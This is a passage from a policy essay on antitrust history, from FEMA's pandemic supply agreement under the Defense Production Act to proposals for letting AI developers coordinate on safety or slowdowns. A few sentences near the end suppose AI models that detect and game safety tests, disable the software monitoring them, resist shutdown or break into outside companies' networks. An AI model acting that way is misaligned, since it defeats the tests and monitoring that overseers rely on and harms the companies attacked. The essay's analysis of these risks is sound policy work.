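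The agreement listed 12 aims for the plans. Companies could help forecast demand, work out where the country needed more manufacturing, plan production together and allocate scarce supplies. They could also cooperate to send supplies to the places FEMA identified as most in need.

One aim was to sort out overlapping orders. In a shortage, a hospital that needs 10,000 gowns might order 10,000 from each of three distributors, hoping that one will deliver. The distributors together see demand for 30,000. If all three deliver, the hospital has 20,000 gowns that others needed. FEMA could find the duplicates by combining the distributors' records, without showing any distributor its rivals' orders.

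The agreement relied heavily on FEMA as an intermediary between competitors. Companies would generally give competitively sensitive information to FEMA rather than to one another, and FEMA would combine the figures and remove names before passing them on. Companies could share such information directly only when necessary and under close supervision. They had to use it solely for the plan, and FEMA would ask them to delete it when they left the agreement, apart from records they had to keep.

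The August agreement did not expressly ban discussion of prices. Its controls on sensitive information would normally have covered a company's prices, and its main committee could not be used to negotiate contracts with the government. Companies that fixed a price outside an approved plan would also have had no defence in court. These limits probably deterred price fixing, but an explicit ban would have been clearer to sales staff.

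FEMA kept the final decision on what companies did under the agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could attend any meeting, review proposed actions and warn participants if an action seemed to fall outside the antitrust protection. This was much closer supervision than the New Deal codes had received. But FEMA had the same conflict as the transport director in the Second World War, because it needed the help of the companies it was supervising.

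### What the agreement achieved

The agreement came too late for the worst shortages of protective equipment, in the spring of 2020, but it could still have been useful later that year. Banks (2021) notes in *Competition policy during pandemics* that shortages in August still forced hospitals to choose which patients would get equipment and services. The first plan appeared in December, as infections were rising towards their winter peak.

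It is hard to say how much the plans helped. Section 708 requires annual reports to Congress on what each agreement contributes and how it affects competition, but a list of meetings and plans doesn't measure how many extra gowns reached hospitals. By the time FEMA had several plans, high prices and strong demand had given manufacturers a year to expand, and the government was also placing priority orders and paying for new capacity. In March 2021 Congress provided $10 billion for using the Defense Production Act against the pandemic, which probably increased output more than coordination among distributors did.

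Auditors and Congress found weaknesses in how agencies used the act. The health department had little experience with it before the pandemic, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that some members of Congress doubted whether FEMA was equipped to use the act's powers alone or coordinate their use by other agencies. FEMA acknowledged that it might not have had enough trained staff, which may have confused other agencies. These criticisms concerned the act as a whole, but they matter for the supply agreement because its safeguards depended on officials who could understand and direct what companies were doing.

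### The faster route through review letters

In March 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about COVID-19 projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information, whereas a business review ordinarily takes months. They also said they would keep prosecuting companies that broke antitrust law when selling products such as masks, and employers who colluded against workers.

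Banks describes three of the resulting letters. The first covered large distributors that were helping FEMA and the health department find new sources of supply, clear bottlenecks and speed up deliveries. The distributors could help the government understand prices, but agreed not to negotiate prices or output with one another or share competitively sensitive information. Officials would monitor many of their conversations, though the companies would sometimes need to talk without an official present. A second letter, a few weeks later, allowed the distributor AmerisourceBergen to help the government find and deliver supplies.

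The third letter went to drug companies developing antibody treatments. They wanted to exchange information on factories, raw materials and supplies, but promised not to discuss prices or the terms on which they bought materials. The Justice Department observed that rivals who know one another's capacity can use that knowledge to restrict output. It approved the exchange because the companies needed the information to produce more.

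These letters, like all business review letters, gave the companies much less legal protection than Section 708 does. In a 2026 article on the competition website ProMarket, Madhavi Singh points out that such a letter still makes later enforcement much less likely. The companies had also given up the conduct most likely to lose them a case. The letters worked well for cooperation that was probably already legal, but would have been a poor basis for dividing up customers.

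Even so, Banks thinks the companies should not have needed permission. He finds it worrying that distributors felt they had to ask for it in the middle of an emergency, and recommends clear exemptions, announced in advance, for joint purchases of equipment to treat patients. A general exemption would have been faster, but companies that were not helping with the pandemic might have used it too. The promise to answer requests within seven days seems a reasonable compromise, at least for companies whose lawyers could prepare a request quickly.

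### Whether the cooperation outlasted the crisis

In 2020 some competition economists warned that companies might continue to cooperate after the emergency had passed. Executives who have learned where their rivals' factories and customers are still know it after the permission expires. Banks also argues that weak antitrust enforcement contributed to both the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis, so relaxing it in a pandemic could make the downturn worse. As a remedy, he proposes that the government set prices and output for crucial goods while it suspends competition. The oil controls of the 1970s suggest that this would create other problems.

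The identical bids that steel and cement makers submitted in 1936 give the economists' warning some support, but the pandemic offers little evidence either way. Companies would have had less to remember from FEMA's combined, anonymous figures than from the old price lists. A quiet understanding among suppliers would also be hard to detect, especially since medical supply prices rose and fell sharply for other reasons. Official tolerance did end after the crisis on at least one point. In 2023 both antitrust agencies withdrew their long-standing guidance on cooperation in healthcare, including the "safety zones" for joint purchasing that they had told companies to consult in 2020.

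The federal public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the agreement was to run until August 17, 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). Companies could keep coordinating until then only under an active plan and at FEMA's direction. To extend the agreement, FEMA and the attorney general would have had to publish new findings that it was still necessary. It is unclear whether they did.

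GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) found that FEMA was the only agency to have set up a new voluntary agreement with industry since 2018. The next attempt, for munitions, began on June 11, 2026, with the White House's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026). In it, Trump made the finding that Section 708 requires, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains. He let the defence secretary seek voluntary agreements with manufacturers. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* named rocket motors and guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply.

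Five days later, a Pentagon official said the department wanted companies to discuss supply problems together in a way that would "normally be problematic" in a competitive market (The Washington Times, 2026). The Pentagon is the main buyer of munitions, so it has a stronger reason than FEMA had to notice if the discussions raise prices.

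## What the AI debate takes from this history

People debating antitrust relief for AI developers in 2026 seldom relied on the war boards or the New Deal codes. Most argued from legal doctrine or the companies' motives. When they cited precedents, they usually chose others, such as bank supervision or lawsuits over unsafe cars. The main attempt to draw lessons for AI from past antitrust cases came several years before the requests for relief.

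### O'Keefe's twelve cases

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, studied how national security had affected antitrust decisions in the United States. He searched legal and historical writing for cases with substantial discussion of the subject and found twelve, the earliest from 1916. For each case he asked whether the security concern and the antitrust concern involved the same conduct, and whether the government sued, threatened to sue or held back. He also asked whether the president took part and, if security and economics called for different decisions, which prevailed.

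The question about conduct was meant to show whether officials use antitrust law as leverage. In O'Keefe's example, a company sells guns to the government and butter to the public, and wants to merge with another butter seller. Officials who threaten to block the merger unless the company cuts its gun prices are using antitrust law for an unrelated purpose. O'Keefe found only one real case of this kind. The government sued the United Fruit Company for economic reasons, suspended the suit for foreign policy reasons, and then revived it to appear unfriendly to the company, which had large interests in Guatemala.

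His most useful finding for the AI debate is that economic considerations gained weight over time when they conflicted with national security. Some well-known cases fit this pattern. In 1942 the service secretaries could postpone a prosecution by writing a letter. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone company AT&T, but the department continued, and AT&T agreed to a breakup the next year. One exception came in 2019, when an appeals court suspended most of an antitrust order against the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Defense and Energy departments had warned that the order threatened national security.

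O'Keefe acknowledged that twelve cases are too few to establish a trend, particularly since security and economics conflicted in only some of them. He also warned that he was not a historian and that sensitive decisions may have left no accessible records. Missing records could bias the result, because officials who quietly decide not to prosecute leave less evidence than officials who argue in court. If the records of recent decisions are still secret, national security may have outweighed economic concerns more often since the 1980s than the study suggests.

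The study also deals mainly with whether the government enforced the law. It helps predict how officials would respond if developers said a slowdown was vital to national security, but not what would happen to prices, output or safety if officials agreed.

### Proposals for more legal room

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has made some of the most detailed proposals for cooperation between AI developers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he wrote that developers could test one another's models, report accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods, share computing power for tests, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold.

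OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this. Commercial secrecy could explain it just as well, since few companies want a rival to examine a product before launch.

Felstead proposes two changes to the law. The first would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act does not cover agreements to restrict output, but Felstead would extend it to temporary, reviewable restrictions that address a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. The second would copy a 2015 law that exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber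 threats.

Congress may do neither, so he also wants the antitrust agencies to issue new guidelines. The agencies opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026. A former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission called the inquiry timely and welcome in a comment for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

A pause is the hardest form of cooperation to defend. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to trust the others. If they sign a formal agreement, a court might find it illegal per se. An arrangement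 in which a common auditor triggers the pauses would fall between the two. The promises, notices and penalties that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed to it.

Felstead relies on existing statutes and doctrine rather than using the war boards or the codes as models. The statutes are good precedents for joint testing and information sharing but weaker ones for a pause, because the research act deliberately excludes limits on output. His amendment would add the specific trigger, time limit and review that the 1933 codes lacked. There is little evidence of how such conditions would work under pressure. The oil-sharing safeguards of 1975 are perhaps the nearest test, but companies never allocated oil under them.

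Developers may not need a new law for the less controversial work. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures give developers more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The review letters of 2020 support his view, at least for cooperation that leaves prices and output alone.

### Moats, liability and motives

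Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded to the waiver request within days. He said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The regulations would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the existing companies cooperate. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set AI policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported a similar charge from the administration and described the companies as having asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

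Ferguson argued from the companies' incentives, but he could have cited the codes. The pencil makers' first draft gave new factories no share of sales, and the steel code banned new blast furnaces. The steel rule worked as a barrier because it bound companies outside the group, as the pencil rule would have. An exemption alone would not bind outsiders, so if three developers voluntarily held back, a fourth would find it easier to catch up.

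The "moat" therefore depends on the regulations that come with the exemption. For example, a compulsory test that costs $20 million would hardly affect a leading developer but could stop a small one from releasing a model.

Two weeks after Ferguson's remarks, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Ferguson's commission would investigate developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. If Congress allowed a slowdown, the commission might have to supervise companies it was also investigating. It was in the same position in 1951, when its staff were finishing a report on the suspected oil cartel while the companies in it coordinated supplies for the government.

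Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, objects to special treatment for AI companies more generally. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that ordinary liability already deters companies from building dangerous products. Investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous lawsuits, and securities regulators can pursue a company that hides such risks from investors. She thinks collusion would weaken this pressure, and that companies can share safety information without colluding.

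Courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, so developers that agreed on a weak standard could cite it in their defence. The argument would not always succeed. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them.

Teachout's historical examples are about liability. She says lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks, while the legal immunity of internet platforms led technology investors to expect special rules. The car and drug cases are good examples of liability working after people had been hurt, but they are less reassuring about a disaster too large for any company to pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage can lose only its own value, so the threat of lawsuits deters it too little.

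Other critics ask who would enforce a slowdown and who would gain from it. Amodei compared his proposed outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of the codes supports Karpf's argument, since companies cheated more openly once they stopped expecting punishment.

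Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to go public. Both facts are reasons to examine the terms of any slowdown closely, but Anthropic could still be right about the danger. Hanley and Rao consider the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still propose a way to structure safety talks.

### The Chamber of Commerce survey

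In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered them two positions: that existing law could already separate genuine safety cooperation from illegal restraints, or that companies needed an exemption or guidance.

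Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate but that agency guidance, such as prompt business review letters, would help. One expert preferred regulating AI in advance. Another did not want the agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it. At least one accepted that explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance.

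The survey collects useful arguments, but it is a poor measure of opinion because the Chamber chose the experts, published their answers anonymously and did not say how many took part. The second position also combined exemptions with guidance, which many respondents wanted to separate. Still, the result is notable because the Chamber itself had supported antitrust immunity for price agreements in 1918.

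Several experts appealed to history without naming a specific episode. One said American antitrust law had long disfavoured exemptions. Courts do interpret exemptions narrowly, but Congress has granted them to exporters, farmers and railroads, among others.

Another said that industries had often used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper rival product. They won the vote, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that they had no antitrust immunity, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

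### How an AI slowdown would differ

In both world wars the government wanted more output and was usually the customer. If steelmakers had secretly limited production, the Army would have noticed the missing steel. Under an AI slowdown, officials would expect fewer new models, so developers could delay a safe model to protect sales of an older one and still appear to be complying.

The industry codes are a closer comparison, since many of them limited output for a public purpose. Wartime officials also approved cuts in the civilian use of scarce materials, but those cuts freed tin and rubber for weapons. During the Korean War, banks and other lenders set a precedent for restraint itself when they agreed in 1951, under the Defense Production Act, to avoid nonessential loans to limit inflation. Lenders could still make any loan they chose, and the programme lasted little more than a year. Its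 effect is hard to judge because interest rates began to rise at about the same time.

Safety is also harder to measure than steel output. Officials could count computing power much as they could count the hours a cotton mill ran under its code, but a limit on computing does not stop developers from finding better algorithms. Passing a safety test is even weaker evidence, because a model may pass if the test missed a danger or if it detected the test and changed its behaviour. A supervisor would have to decide what the tests should cover and when a pass was good enough evidence. If only the developers had the expertise to judge this, the supervisor would depend on them, as Rubber Reserve depended on the tyre and oil companies.

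The small number of frontier developers would make supervision easier. The National Recovery Administration had to oversee hundreds of industries, whereas a few dozen inspectors could cover every leading AI company. But collusion is also easier among a few companies, as the cement makers showed, and it can continue after permission to cooperate ends. Developers would find it harder to agree on prices than cement makers did, because AI models differ more than cement does, but a delay in better models could keep prices up without an agreement.

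Foreign developers would limit what any American agreement could achieve. The codes let the president restrict imports, but a government would find it much harder to keep out a model that anyone can download. Foreign competition would protect customers, who could switch if American companies raised prices or delayed too long, but it would also weaken the slowdown. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. An agreement that covered every serious competitor would slow AI most effectively but leave customers with the fewest alternatives.

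### A limit on training under three regimes

Suppose developers A, B and C each plan to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ computing operations. They agree to stay below 10²⁷ until their current models pass agreed tests of whether they obey a shutdown order and refuse to attack other companies' networks. With 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer would reach the limit in about 116 days. An inspector with access to the chips could therefore check compliance reasonably well.

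If the developers did not have legal permission for the agreement, a customer could sue on the grounds that it limits output. The table shows what they would have needed to get permission under two historical regimes, and what they would need today under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

| | 1933 code | 1942 certificate | Voluntary agreement today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president | Chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the attorney general | A Senate-confirmed official and the attorney general |
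| Required finding | The association represents the industry, and the code does not promote monopoly or oppress small firms | The agreement is "requisite to the prosecution of the war" | It is necessary for national defence, and no less anticompetitive alternative would work |
| Who has to obey | Every American developer | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Who supervises | A code authority, usually drawn from the industry | The statute names no monitor | Federal officials, including both antitrust agencies |
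| Protection from customers' lawsuits | Immunity | Immunity | A defence that the companies have to prove |

Under the 1933 act, A, B and C would have needed a trade association that represented the whole industry. They would also have had to set minimum wages and maximum hours, which have nothing to do with the danger. In return, the code would have bound a fourth developer, D, even if D had opposed it. The maximum fine of $500 a day, roughly $12,500 in today's money, would hardly matter to D, which would be spending $4.8 million a day on computing at $2 an hour for each chip. After *Schechter*, Congress could not revive this arrangement.

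The certificate would have been much simpler. Section 12 of the 1942 act covered decisions not to act, so it could have covered a promise not to train. The developers would not have needed a public hearing or independent tests, and the attorney general could have chosen not to publish the terms. The main obstacle would have been showing a link to the war. The chairman could plausibly have certified the agreement if the developers planned to lend their spare chips to the armed forces, but hardly if they planned to leave the chips idle. Even with a certificate in place, D would have remained free to train.

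To start the process today, a federal official would have to find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, which the Defense Production Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. After AI agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, an official could probably make that finding.

The attorney general's finding would be harder to make, because the developers could first try sharing test results, which would restrict competition less. The plan would also have to state the training limit, the tests, who would judge them and what would end the restriction. D could object that three leading companies do not fairly represent the industry.

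Such a process could also be too slow. FEMA took 270 days from the declaration of the COVID-19 emergency to publish its first plan. Felstead cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would more than quadruple in 270 days, and tests the developers chose at the start might be out of date.

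Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limit directly, as Felstead suggests. Anthropic needs no antitrust permission for a limit it sets alone, and it already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed speed limit to its own work, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*.

An agreement only to share test results would need much less protection from antitrust law. If company A discovered in March that its model could disable the software monitoring it, companies B and C could check their own models in April. Each company would then decide separately whether to delay a release. If all three delayed, that alone would not prove they had agreed to do so.

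In 1933, the developers would not have needed a code to exchange test results. During the Second World War, they could have cleared the exchange with the Justice Department, as the penicillin programme did. Today, a business review letter would probably be enough, provided they shared completed tests and did not discuss release dates or prices. They could also send the results to an independent body, which would remove commercial details before passing the results on.

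Sharing results would not remove the pressure to race, though. If A learned that B's model had failed a test and would take three months to fix, A might release its own model sooner to take B's customers.
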